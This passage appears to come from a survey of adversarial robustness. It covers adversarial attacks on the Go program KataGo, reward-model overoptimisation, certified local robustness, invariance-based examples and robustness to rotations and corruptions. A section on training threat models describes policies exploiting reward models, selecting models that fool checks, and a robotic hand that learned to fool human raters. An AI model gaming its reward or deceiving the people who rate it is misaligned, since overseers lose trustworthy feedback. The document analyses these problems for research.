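In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences by training new adversaries against each. For the first, KataGo's developer had already started a small fraction of its training games from positions with rings. For the second, the researchers alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. For the third, they built a new program around a vision transformer, a different kind of network, in case KataGo's convolutional network was causing the weakness. The table shows how often the new adversaries won. The 27% figure comes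 from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR AI.

| Defended program | Attack | Program's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo trained on ring positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| The same | A new trick that makes KataGo give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
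| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, by the ninth-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same | Ring, by a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| The same | Ring, by the same separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. After each of the nine rounds, KataGo could beat the adversary it had just trained against in more than 95% of games, given enough visits. But it had learned to handle only particular versions of the ring, and the next adversary found another. The versions look much alike to a person, who can easily defend against all of them.

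Playing very well on average therefore does not guarantee playing well in the worst case, even in a game where every opponent is trying to win. The experiments do not rule out a robust Go program. Nine rounds may be too few, especially since finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defences, and other ways of learning may work better.

Smaller games offer some support for this. *GARIP* (2026) tests a form of self-play that keeps a program close to a running average of its earlier versions. In Connect Four, an opponent newly trained to exploit this program beat it in 43% of games, compared with 76–86% against programs trained with plain self-play or methods that use a fixed reference. Yet the plain self-play program beat the *GARIP* program by 59% to 40% when the two met, so a developer who chose between them on that result would have picked the one that is easier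 to exploit. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports a similar result in a card game, where closely matched programs were 28 percentage points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them, though with only one training run for each.

The Go adversary was too weak to win by good play, so it could win only by exploiting KataGo's errors. A policy trained against a reward model can also raise its score by writing better answers, and usually does so at first.

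### Whether safe training needs a robust scorer

Some of the researchers behind the Go attacks think their results matter beyond Go, because many plans for making advanced AI safe use one model to train or check another, for example as a reward model or as the judge of a debate between AI systems. If training can find errors in this helper model, the main model may learn to satisfy the helper instead of the people whose judgment it represents. The Go attacks suggest that making the helper more capable will not remove such errors.

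On this argument, the danger is greatest when a model is trained on the helper's score. It is smaller when the model only imitates human examples, because imitation does not reward it for finding the helper's errors, but imitation also limits the model to roughly human ability. The danger is also smaller when the helper only checks the finished model. However, if developers adjust the training and try again after every failed check, they may end up selecting a model that fools the check.

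Critics reply that a reward model only has to be right about the answers the current policy gives, and developers can keep the policy from changing much between updates. If the policy starts to exploit an error, the bad answers appear in the next batch that people judge, and the reward model learns from them. A less robust reward model would then need more human judgements, but training could still succeed.

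If developers split the same total distance d into k stages and retrain the reward model before each, the formula from Gao and colleagues predicts an extra gain in true quality of βd log k. At the distance where true quality would peak with a single stage, ten stages would more than triple the gain. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction. It assumes that α and β stay the same throughout, and it must fail when the stages become very short.

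The nine rounds of Go partly support both sides. KataGo learned to beat its current adversary, which is all the critics ask of a reward model. But the errors did not run out, so developers might have to keep correcting them for as long as training continues. The critics' argument also depends on people recognising bad answers. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Updating the reward model would not have helped there, because the people supplying the corrections were fooled as well.

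Limiting how far a policy can move from its starting point also limits how much it can improve. It isn't a complete safeguard either, because a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal. Training directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model, doesn't by itself avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the same formula describes how quality rises and falls under such methods.

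The critics' case is strongest for tasks where people can judge answers reliably and often, but developers most need a model to score work that people cannot check, where the case is weakest.

### A threat model for training

The adversary here is the training process. It gets a score for every answer the policy tries, so it has query access by construction, and nobody bans it after a failed attempt. Its main limit is K, the furthest that the policy may move from its starting point. If r̂ is the reward model's score, r is true quality and x is a request, training approximates

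$$\pi_K = \arg\max_{\pi:\ \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\le K} \mathbb{E}\left[\hat r(x,y)\right]$$

and the developer should judge the result by

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_K}\left[r(x,y)\right]$$

The reward model is robust enough for a given limit K if the true quality of the policy's answers has not begun to fall at K. It may still overrate many answers that the policy cannot reach within that limit.

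Because r cannot be observed directly, the developer has to pay for careful human judgements at several points in training. Suppose people prefer the new policy's answers to the original ones 60% of the time at a divergence of 5, 66% at 10 and 58% at 20, while the score rises throughout. The developer should go back to the version at 10, or retrain the reward model before continuing. An average can hide a rare but dangerous exploit, so some of the judgements should cover the highest-scoring and most unusual answers. If the developer saves money by using a second model in place of human judges, its ratings should be kept out of training and should not be used to choose among many versions, because either use would make that model another target of optimisation.

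## Local sensitivity: small changes should not alter the output

Some researchers think a classifier should give inputs very close to a training example the same label as that example. They object when it doesn't, even if such errors are rare or harmless. This differs from the concern about reward models, whose errors matter because training makes them common.

Goodfellow and colleagues limited their argument about the precision of 8-bit images to problems with well-separated classes, and the argument justifies only very small balls. The usual limit for CIFAR-10, 8/255, is eight times the smallest difference an 8-bit image can record, so it needs another justification, which is that people still see the same thing. For MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues allowed changes of a quarter of the full range, because each pixel roughly records ink or no ink and people can still read the altered digits.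 Adversarial training gives every image in the ball the label of the original, which is right only if the true label is the same throughout the ball.

Training on randomly altered images does not produce the stability these researchers want. Goodfellow and colleagues trained two networks on digits with random noise added, and a one-step attack still fooled them 86.2% and 90.4% of the time, compared with 17.9% after adversarial training. In their review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) report that random noise must be very strong to change most networks' labels, but that for almost any image, a tiny step in some direction changes the label.

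### Local robustness and how to prove it

Mangal and colleagues define a classifier F as ε-locally robust at an input x if

$$\|x'-x\|_p \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; F(x') = F(x) \quad \text{for every input } x'$$

A classifier that labels every picture "pig" is locally robust everywhere, because the definition doesn't mention the correct label. Researchers therefore usually count only the robust inputs that the model also labels correctly. A classifier that uses more than one label can't be locally robust at every possible input, because inputs just on either side of the boundary between two labels are close together but get different labels. The aim is therefore local robustness at the inputs the model is likely to receive.

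One way to prove it uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a function can change. Most classifiers compute a score for each class and output the class with the highest score. Let m be the gap between the top score and the next highest at x. If the gap between the top class and any rival changes by at most L per unit of distance, then after a move of length d the top class still leads by at least m − Ld. The label therefore cannot change within a radius of

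$$r = \frac{m}{L}$$

With a gap of 2 and L = 4, the radius is 0.5. Multiplying all the scores by ten would not change the radius, because it would multiply both the gap and L by ten.

The check is a single division, but finding a good value for L is hard. Developers usually multiply the limits for each layer, so any overestimates compound. If the limit for each of ten layers is 10% too high, L is about 2.6 times too high and the certified radius is only 39% of what it could be. Developers therefore design networks whose layers have limits that are easy to calculate. Mangal and colleagues point out that standard attention layers, which language models rely on, have no such limit.

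Exact methods avoid the slack but are slow. On one small network, leading methods took up to five minutes per image and still reached an answer in at most 80% of cases. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) therefore uses networks with a built-in Lipschitz constant of 1 and reports certified accuracy as a conservative estimate of true robust accuracy.

Randomised smoothing works with almost any classifier. The developer makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, and outputs the label that the classifier gives most often. The certificate applies to this vote, not to the original classifier. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, give a general formula for the radius. If the top label has probability p and one rival could have all the rest, it becomes

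$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and a share p of the standard normal distribution lies below Φ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is about 0.64 in straight-line distance.

The formula describes the worst case, in which a flat boundary separates the noisy copies labelled "pig" from the rest. Moving the input straight towards that boundary lowers the share of "pig" labels as fast as possible. With these numbers, a move of 0.64 lowers the share from 90% to 50%, where the vote could change.

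The developer can't measure p exactly, so they use a low estimate based on a limited number of copies. If all of 1,000 copies get the same label, p is at least 0.993 at 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of about 1.23. If all of 100,000 copies get the same label, the radius is still only about 1.91, although the computation takes a hundred times as long. Stronger noise can extend the radius, but it also makes the pictures harder to recognise, which tends to lower p. Smoothing takes so much computation that, as Mangal and colleagues report, researchers typically test it on only 1% of the validation images in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

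### Whether accuracy and local robustness conflict

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images, and some researchers concluded that this trade-off was inevitable. The trade-off would be inevitable if images of different classes were so close together that the balls around them overlapped. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distances in four datasets, including SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which covers a subset of ImageNet's classes.

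| Dataset | Usual ε | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

Each distance is the largest difference between two images in any single pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Yang and colleagues first removed a few duplicate or very noisy images from SVHN and Restricted ImageNet. In all four datasets, half the smallest distance between images of different classes is larger than the usual ε, so balls of radius ε around such images do not overlap.

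Yang and colleagues then proved that a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and locally robust if the classes are separated like this. Suppose that any two images of different classes are at least 2r apart, and that the classifier gives each input the class of the nearest image. If a picture of a cat is changed by less than r, it is still less than r from the original and more than r from any image of another class, so the label is still "cat".

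The proof shows that such a classifier exists, not how to train one. The classifier measures distances to all possible images in each class, but a developer has only a sample of them. The measurements in the table also come from samples, so the full classes may be closer together than it suggests. Yang and colleagues reply that closer pairs of images from different classes must be rare, because none appeared in the test sets.

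Tsipras and colleagues earlier constructed an artificial task in which every highly accurate classifier has low robust accuracy. Mangal and colleagues object that in this task two inputs can be arbitrarily close, or even identical, and still have different correct labels. Any locally robust classifier would therefore make errors on it, so the example is little guide to tasks in which nearby inputs have the same correct label.

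If the trade-off is not built into the images, it must come from the training methods. The three most robust methods that Yang and colleagues tested, including adversarial training, did much better on training images than on new ones. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed the gap for two of the methods. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* also concludes that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses that the amount of training data matters.

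### What local robustness is good for

A certificate covers one input, but Mangal and colleagues prove what a set of certificates guarantees about a model as a whole. They define verified robust accuracy (VRA) as the share of inputs that the model labels correctly and for which a certifier proves ε-local robustness. If an adversary moves each input by at most ε, in any way at all,

$$\text{accuracy under attack} \;\ge\; \text{VRA}$$

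For an input that counts towards VRA, the certificate guarantees that the model's label stays the same wherever the adversary moves the input. The model would be wrong if the true label changed, so the theorem assumes that inputs with different true labels are at least 2ε apart and that the true label is constant within ε of each input. A developer has to estimate VRA from a test set, but with 10,000 random images the estimate is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true figure at 95% confidence.

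Mangal and colleagues also value local robustness as a sign of conceptual soundness. Adversarial changes are designed to mean nothing to a person, so a model that changes its answer in response must be relying on some feature that people would not accept as a reason. However, a locally robust model may still rely on such features. For example, a model that recognises dogs by the tennis balls beside them could be locally robust, since a change of 8/255 per value is not enough to erase a ball.

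Adversarial training can have other benefits. Goodfellow and colleagues found that it lowered one MNIST network's error on ordinary digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. Mangal and colleagues cite studies in which robustness improved transfer learning (adapting a trained network to a new task) and others in which it made predictions easier to interpret. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues report that robust networks' internal representations seem closer to human intuition, but they treat this as a hypothesis that still needs confirmation.

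A developer can also certify each input while the system is running and have the model decline to answer when the check fails. If an attacker moved the input by at most ε and the check still passes, the original input lies within the certified ball, so the attack has not changed the label. An attacker can still make the model less useful by causing many checks to fail.

Cullen and colleagues accept this reasoning for attackers who stay within ε, but they doubt that real attackers will. Someone who alters a photograph enough can make the model confidently give the wrong label, and the altered photograph may then receive a certificate of its own. The certificate correctly shows that the model gives the same label to all nearby images, but not whether anybody has tampered with the photograph. In an extreme case, a classifier that always gives the same label with a probability of 0.75 can certify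 every input, even though it is nearly useless.

A certificate for one kind of distance may also give little protection against another. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing every value by t moves the image a straight-line distance of about 55t. The smoothing certificate with a radius of 0.64 therefore covers such changes only up to about 3/255, well short of the usual limit of 8/255. Mangal and colleagues chart published results for Lipschitz methods at a straight-line radius of 36/255. A change of that length, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, would alter each value by less than 1/255.

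Cullen and colleagues also warn that an attacker who can see certificates learns where to search for adversarial examples, and that a company that takes the word "guarantee" literally may neglect other protection. They argue that this false confidence is likely to outweigh the security gained from partial protection, although they measure neither effect. These are good reasons not to rely on a certificate for security, but it still proves local robustness, which is enough for someone whose goal is local sensitivity.

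### When the true label changes

A classifier can also be too insensitive. If a small change turns a picture of a 3 into a 5 and the model still answers "3", researchers call the changed picture an invariance-based adversarial example. A test that keeps the original label would count the model's wrong answer as correct.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) found that classifiers trained to resist norm-bounded changes were more vulnerable to such examples than undefended ones. The same researchers measured the effect in more detail in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020). Their program took an MNIST digit, looked for a similar digit of another class, shifted or rotated the second digit slightly to align it with the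 first, and then changed the first to resemble the second as closely as the norm bound allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the altered digits, mixed with unaltered ones.

When each pixel could change by up to 0.3, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit for 21% of the program's images and 26% of the handmade ones. At a limit of 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%.

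Tramèr and colleagues gave the altered images to a network with a certified accuracy of at least 87% at the 0.4 limit. The network kept the original label for 96% of the program's images, as its certificate would suggest, but agreed with people on only 63% of them. On the handmade images it agreed with people 12% of the time, about the same as guessing. The certificate's proof is correct, but the label it guarantees no longer fits many of the images.

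Training for robustness made this failure more common. On the images that people relabelled at the 0.3 limit, an undefended network gave the same label as people 33% of the time, while a network given Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training at the same limit never did. These percentages are rough because people relabelled only about twenty of the program's images at that limit. However, the pattern held for other defences and at the 0.4 limit, and even in networks trained to withstand changes below 0.1.

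This is consistent with the distances that Yang and colleagues measured, which are only between images in the dataset. The closest MNIST training digits of different classes are 0.737 apart, so balls of radius 0.3 around them do not overlap. The dataset contains only clean, centred and almost purely black and white digits. The altered images contain greys and stray strokes that never occur there, and people can still read them. So the classes in the dataset are well separated, even though the assumption that the true label is constant throughout each ball is false. Mangal and colleagues' theorem also relies on that assumption.

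The narrowness of the dataset also explains how a network can become so insensitive without losing accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues point out that counting the bright pixels in an MNIST image is a fairly good way to recognise an 8, and that this count is stable under changes of up to 0.4. The count would presumably be a poor clue for digits more generally. When the researchers added shifted and rotated digits to the training data, the networks agreed with people more often, but those trained to tolerate large changes still did worse than an undefended network.

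### Results on CIFAR-10

Researchers compare norm-ball defences on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores networks with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks. On CIFAR-10, with changes limited to 8/255, the best score was about 71% in 2023. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, raised it to 74% by training a network on 300 million artificial images, far more than the 50,000 photographs in the original training set. The best accuracy on unaltered images is close to 100%.

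Bartoldson and colleagues also trained networks of many sizes on different amounts and qualities of data, then fitted formulas to predict robust accuracy at larger scales. They predict that it will rise slowly and level off near 90%. Even with unlimited perfect data, reaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, up to a billion times as many as they used for their best network. They estimate that this would take 25,000 leading chips about 3,000 years. A prediction so far beyond the data is uncertain, and a better training method could make it obsolete.

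The researchers then ran a small study in which they showed people some of the attacked images that had fooled their best network. People also often rejected the original label, such as "horse" for one image. The researchers estimate that human accuracy on attacked images is about 90%, which suggests that roughly 10% of the images no longer fitted their labels.

If that estimate is right, 100% accuracy is the wrong target. Suppose an attack produces 100 images, ten of which have changed class. Because accuracy is measured against the original labels, a classifier that agrees with people on all 100 would score 90%, and one that scores 100% would be wrong about ten. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that attacks should produce only images that still fit their original labels.

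These images came from attacks on an already robust network. Bartoldson and colleagues cite evidence that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones, which mostly work on people only when the viewing time is short. The share of unsuitable images may therefore grow as networks become more robust, even if epsilon stays the same.

The gap between 74% and 90% is still large. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues write in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) that progress on RobustBench has levelled off in recent years. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli still considered networks nowhere near as robust as human vision in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (March 2026).

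Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. They studied the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence, and counted the independent directions in which those images vary. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the set varied in about 3,060 of a possible 3,072 directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. A set that varies in nearly every direction fills so much of the space that almost any photograph lies close to it, so a small change is enough to make the network classify a dog as a cat. In a simplified model, the average squared distance from a random image to such a set fell from about 500 to about 50 as the set grew from a few dimensions to all 3,072. On the same scale, two random images are about 512 apart.

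If the explanation is right, more robust networks should have sets with fewer dimensions, and Salvatore and colleagues confirmed this in 18 networks. Even the most robust networks had sets with far more dimensions than real photographs. The evidence is a correlation, though, and the count may be inflated because they collected images by starting from random noise, which varies in every direction, and adjusting it only until the network became confident. In a test of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, a string of random letters produced as many dimensions as "a photo of a bedroom", which suggests that the measured dimension has little to do with what a class means.

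### Distances that depend on the task

The mismatch between distance and meaning that Goodfellow found in MNIST also affects photographs, and changing epsilon cannot fix it. Tramèr and colleagues show two altered versions of a goldfinch photograph, one with faint noise all over it and one with a pineapple where the bird was. Both are the same straight-line distance from the original, so an epsilon small enough to exclude the pineapple also excludes the noisy version. A model can then pass the test while still reacting to the noise.

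A better measure of distance would place a photograph closer to every image with the same true label than to any image with a different one. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. With the measure and one labelled example per class, anyone could classify a new image by finding the nearest example.

Mangal and colleagues defend norm balls partly because nobody can write down a formula for similarity of meaning. Researchers could train a second network to judge similarity, but an attacker might fool both networks at once. Muthukumar and colleagues note that all such learned measures are vulnerable to attack.

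Their own proposal, called projected displacement, uses a formula based on the training data. For a photograph x, they take a selection of training images from other classes and treat the direction towards each one as unsafe. They then score a change δ by how far it goes in the worst of these directions:

$$d(x,\delta) = \max_{u}\frac{\max(\langle\delta,u\rangle,\,0)}{g(x,u)}$$

Here u is a vector of length one in an unsafe direction, ⟨δ, u⟩ is how far the change δ moves the image in that direction, and g is half the distance to the training image in that direction. Suppose the only unsafe direction leads from a photograph of a rose hip to a photograph of a strawberry 10 units away. Then g is 5, so a move of 2 units towards the strawberry scores 0.4 and a move of 5 units scores 1. A much larger change at right angles to that direction scores zero.

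Muthukumar and colleagues tested projected displacement on ImageNet photographs with 30 common types of damage, such as blur, noise, compression and snow, each at five strengths. They compared this damage with replacing the whole photograph with one of another class. The usual measure of a change's size is the largest change to any single pixel value. Many kinds of harmless damage were as large as a complete replacement by this measure, so no single limit on it could allow the damage and exclude the replacements. A limit on projected displacement could allow most of the damage and still exclude replacements. So could a limit on the distance measured by DreamSim, a network trained on people's judgements of similarity.

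But replacing an entire photograph is an easy case. A few well-chosen strokes can also change the true label, as the handmade digits show, and such a change may not point towards any of the selected training images. The researchers describe an ideal version of their measure that never conflicts with the true labels, but it requires knowing the true label of every possible image. The practical version is an approximation, and it also gives high scores to severe weather effects that hide much of a picture.

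### A threat model for local sensitivity

The adversary in this threat model is only a way to search the ball for inputs that change the output. The tester gives it full knowledge of the model and as many attempts as the computing budget allows, because a more limited search could miss these inputs and make an unstable model look stable. The adversary's motives and costs don't matter, nor does how often the inputs it finds would occur in use.

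The tester still has to choose epsilon, the radius of the ball, which should be small enough that the true label does not change. To check this, the tester should ask people to try to change the true label of some sample images within that limit, and choose a smaller epsilon if they succeed. Automated searches are not enough, since Tramèr and colleagues' program changed people's answers for 37% of digits at a limit where a person with an image editor changed them for 88%. For most photographs, the resulting ball will be much smaller than the range of changes that people can ignore, such as a rotation or a change of lighting.

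The score can then be a range. If a certifier proves that the model labels 60% of test images correctly throughout their balls, and the best attack fails on 70%, the true score for that test set lies between 60% and 70%.

A second test should check for insensitivity by collecting slightly larger changes that people judge to alter the class, and measuring how often the model's answer changes to match. If a new version of the model gains five points on the first test but loses twenty on the second, it has probably learned to ignore something that matters to the class.

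## Semantic generalisation: large changes that keep the meaning

Semantic generalisation requires a model that recognises a pig in a photograph to still recognise it in a tilted, dim or blurred copy, as a person would.

Norm balls leave out most versions of an image that keep its meaning. Suppose a 32-by-32-pixel picture, the size used in CIFAR-10, is black on the left and white on the right. Sliding it one pixel to the right, which most people would not notice, turns a column of 32 white pixels black. Those pixels change by the full range, so the ℓ∞ distance is 255/255, compared with the usual limit of 8/255. An ℓ∞ ball large enough to include the shifted picture would include every possible picture. The straight-line (ℓ2) distance is about 9.8, roughly 70 times the radius of 36/255 at which researchers compare Lipschitz certificates.

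### Rotations and shifts

Researchers can instead define the perturbation set by the operation that produces its members. If T(x, θ) is the result of transforming x with the setting θ, and Θ is the range of allowed settings, then

$$S(x) = \{T(x,\theta) : \theta \in \Theta\}$$

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, used rotations combined with small shifts. A pixel at (u, v), measured from the centre of the picture, moves to

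$$u' = u\cos\theta - v\sin\theta + \delta u, \qquad v' = u\sin\theta + v\cos\theta + \delta v$$

Rotating an image by 30 degrees and shifting it 3 pixels sideways moves a pixel at (10, 0) to about (11.66, 5). The researchers allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction and shifts of roughly 10% of the image's size, which is 3 pixels for CIFAR-10. The range has to suit the task, because a handwritten 6 is still a 6 after a 30-degree rotation but becomes a 9 after a 180-degree one.

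A rotation angle, a horizontal shift and a vertical shift define every version in this set, however many pixels the picture has, so a tester can search the set by brute force. Engstrom and colleagues tried every combination of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, or 775 versions of each picture, and counted the picture as a failure if the network mislabelled any of them. They compared ordinary training with two alternatives. The first rotated and shifted each training picture at random. The second made ten random versions of each picture and trained on the one with the highest loss, which is adversarial training with a very rough search.

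| Dataset | Training | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | On a random version | On the worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
| MNIST | Random versions | 99.5% | 99.4% | 95.8% |
| MNIST | Worst of ten | 99.5% | 99.4% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random versions | 90.0% | 90.9% | 58.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Worst of ten | 91.3% | 92.4% | 69.2% |
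| ImageNet | Ordinary | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet | Random versions | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |
| ImageNet | Worst of ten | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |

A network's average and worst-case accuracy can be very different. After training on randomly rotated and shifted images, the CIFAR-10 network handled a random rotation about as well as no rotation, but it still misclassified four in ten pictures at some combination of angle and shift. On ImageNet, the same training lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by ten percentage points and barely improved worst-case accuracy. Training on the worst of ten random versions of each image improved worst-case accuracy much more, without lowering accuracy on unaltered photographs. Adding a vote over the network's predictions for several randomly transformed copies of each input brought worst-case accuracy on ImageNet to 56%.

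Engstrom and colleagues tested whether the errors arose because rotating a picture pushes its corners out of the frame. They placed the pictures on a larger black canvas so that nothing was lost, and an ordinarily trained ImageNet network's accuracy still fell from 73.6% to 15.4%.

Gradient attacks work well for searching a norm ball, but they worked poorly here. On CIFAR-10, a gradient attack left the ordinary network with 62.7% accuracy, whereas ten random guesses reduced it to 20.1%. The loss rises and falls many times as the angle changes, so an attack that follows the gradient gets stuck at a low local maximum. A tester who relied on the usual norm-ball attack would have greatly overestimated the network's robustness.

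### Fog, blur and other damage

Nobody chooses the worst possible fog, so for natural damage an average is often the more sensible score. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define corruption robustness as

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\right]$$

where c is a kind of damage and C reflects how often each kind occurs. Their benchmark, ImageNet-C, approximates this with 15 kinds of damage to ImageNet photographs, including sensor noise, motion blur, snow, fog and heavy compression, each at five strengths.

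Some kinds are much harder than others, so they divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. For damage c, with E as the error rate at strength s,

$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

They then average over the 15 kinds and express the result as a percentage. ResNet-50 scored 76.7%. On undamaged photographs it made 55% as many errors as AlexNet (23.9% against 43.5%), so it had improved less on damaged photographs than on undamaged ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich also measured how much the damage reduced each network's accuracy, and found almost no improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50.

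A companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, contains short sequences in which a photograph changes very slightly between frames, for example by sliding one pixel at a time. The score is how often the network's prediction changes between neighbouring frames. It doesn't depend on the correct labels, so a network that gave the same wrong answer throughout would score perfectly.

All these networks are now long out of date. Their results help explain what the tests measure and why researchers took up the problem, but they are a poor guide to the accuracy of models in 2026. ImageNet-C's rule about training is less dated. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage developers from training on the kinds of damage in the benchmark, because they want to test how well a network handles damage it was not trained on. They cite earlier work in which training a network on one type of blur was not enough for it to handle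 other types.

### Learning the set from examples

A programmer can write down a rotation exactly, and can imitate fog with a formula, but the way evening light changes a room is too complicated. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, propose learning such changes from pairs of pictures, one of which is an altered version of the other. They train a generator g, a network that takes a picture x and a short list of numbers z, called a code, and outputs an altered picture. The perturbation set is then

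$$S(x) = \{g(z,x) : \|z\| \le \varepsilon\}$$

A norm ball still limits the change, but it applies to the code z instead of the pixels, so a small step in z can change many pixels together, as turning on a lamp does.

A learned set might be wrong, so Wong and Kolter test it in two ways on pairs that the generator has not seen. First, they check whether the set contains a close match for the real altered picture. A set without one omits changes that actually happen, so worst-case results on it would be too optimistic. Second, they check whether randomly drawn codes are likely to produce the real altered pictures, which matters if the developer wants to use the draws as extra training data. On real scenes photographed under different lights, the best match in the set had an error of 0.006, compared with 0.049 for a random draw.

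Neither test directly checks that the set excludes changes of meaning. A set of all possible pictures would pass the first test perfectly. It would do badly on the second, because samples from it would rarely be real alterations. But a generator that occasionally turned a cat into a dog could still pass both.

Wong and Kolter used their sets for adversarial training and for randomised smoothing. Training on a learned set of CIFAR-10 damage made networks more accurate on the kinds of damage in the pairs and on other kinds. They also trained networks to outline the objects in a room and certified that these networks tolerate lighting changes within the learned set.

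Pairs can be hard to collect, since nobody can photograph the same street at the same moment with and without snow. *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, Hassani and Pappas, 2020) trains networks against "models of natural variation", which a developer can write by hand or learn. According to Wong and Kolter, the learned version translates between whole datasets, such as clear pictures and snowy ones, so it needs no matched pairs, but it suits simpler changes. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which includes this work, reports that the resulting networks did significantly better than networks given ordinary or norm-ball training under snow, haze and changes of lighting and contrast, on digits and traffic signs.

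### Letting people decide

The most direct way to find out whether a picture still shows a bird is to ask people. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest with human judges. Defenders would submit a model that labels each picture as a bird or a bicycle, or abstains. Attackers would get the model's code and parameters and could submit any picture, whether altered, staged or drawn. An attack would succeed if every judge agreed that the picture was obviously a bird but the model called it a bicycle, or the reverse. The first defence to last 90 days without such a mistake would win half of the prize money.

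This removes the need for a formula, but every attack requires human labour, so the proposal capped each team at ten attacks a day. It also leaves out all pictures on which the judges disagree.

Letting models abstain makes the contest a weaker test of semantic generalisation. A model had to answer correctly on 80% of a private set of ordinary photographs, but could abstain on every attack. A model that recognised only typical photographs and abstained on every drawing, silhouette or odd angle could therefore win. Such a model would be valuable in a car, which can slow down when the model abstains, but it would not recognise a child's drawing of a bird. To measure semantic generalisation, a tester would also have to count how often the model abstains on pictures that people recognise easily.

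### Proofs for transformations

*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) extends randomised smoothing to hand-written transformations. The developer transforms copies of the picture by random amounts, for example by making them lighter or darker, instead of adding noise to every pixel. The classifier's most common answer across the copies becomes the prediction.

The method works most easily for transformations that Li and colleagues call resolvable, meaning that applying the transformation twice always has the same effect as applying it once with some other setting:

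$$T(T(x,\alpha),\beta) = T(x,\gamma(\alpha,\beta))$$

Brightness is an example, since raising it by 0.1 and then by 0.2 is the same as raising it by 0.3. If an attacker brightens the picture before the developer adds random brightness changes, the copies have the same spread of brightness around a different centre. The share of votes for each label can therefore change only gradually. For transformations that add up in this way, with settings drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the certified radius has the same formula as for pixel noise, σΦ⁻¹(p), where p is the share of votes for the top label. With σ = 0.3 and p = 0.9, the certificate covers any change of brightness up to 0.38 of the full range. That is about 12 times the usual norm-ball limit of 8/255, because the proof has to cover only one number, not every combination of pixel changes.

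Li and colleagues reported that an attacker who tried random brightness changes of up to 40% could reduce a leading ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 74.4% to 21.8%. *General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023) later compared their method with a newer one. Li and colleagues' method certified 68% of ImageNet pictures against brightness changes in that range, and the newer method certified 69%. For shifts of up to 56 pixels, the newer method raised the certified share from 28% to 49%.

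Rotation is harder because of interpolation. In the example above, a pixel moved to (11.66, 5), but a digital picture has pixels only at whole-number positions. Software therefore calculates each pixel of the rotated picture as a weighted average of nearby pixels in the original, which blurs the picture slightly. Rotating by 10 degrees and then by 20 averages twice, so the result differs from a single rotation by 30 degrees. The argument about brightness therefore fails for rotation.

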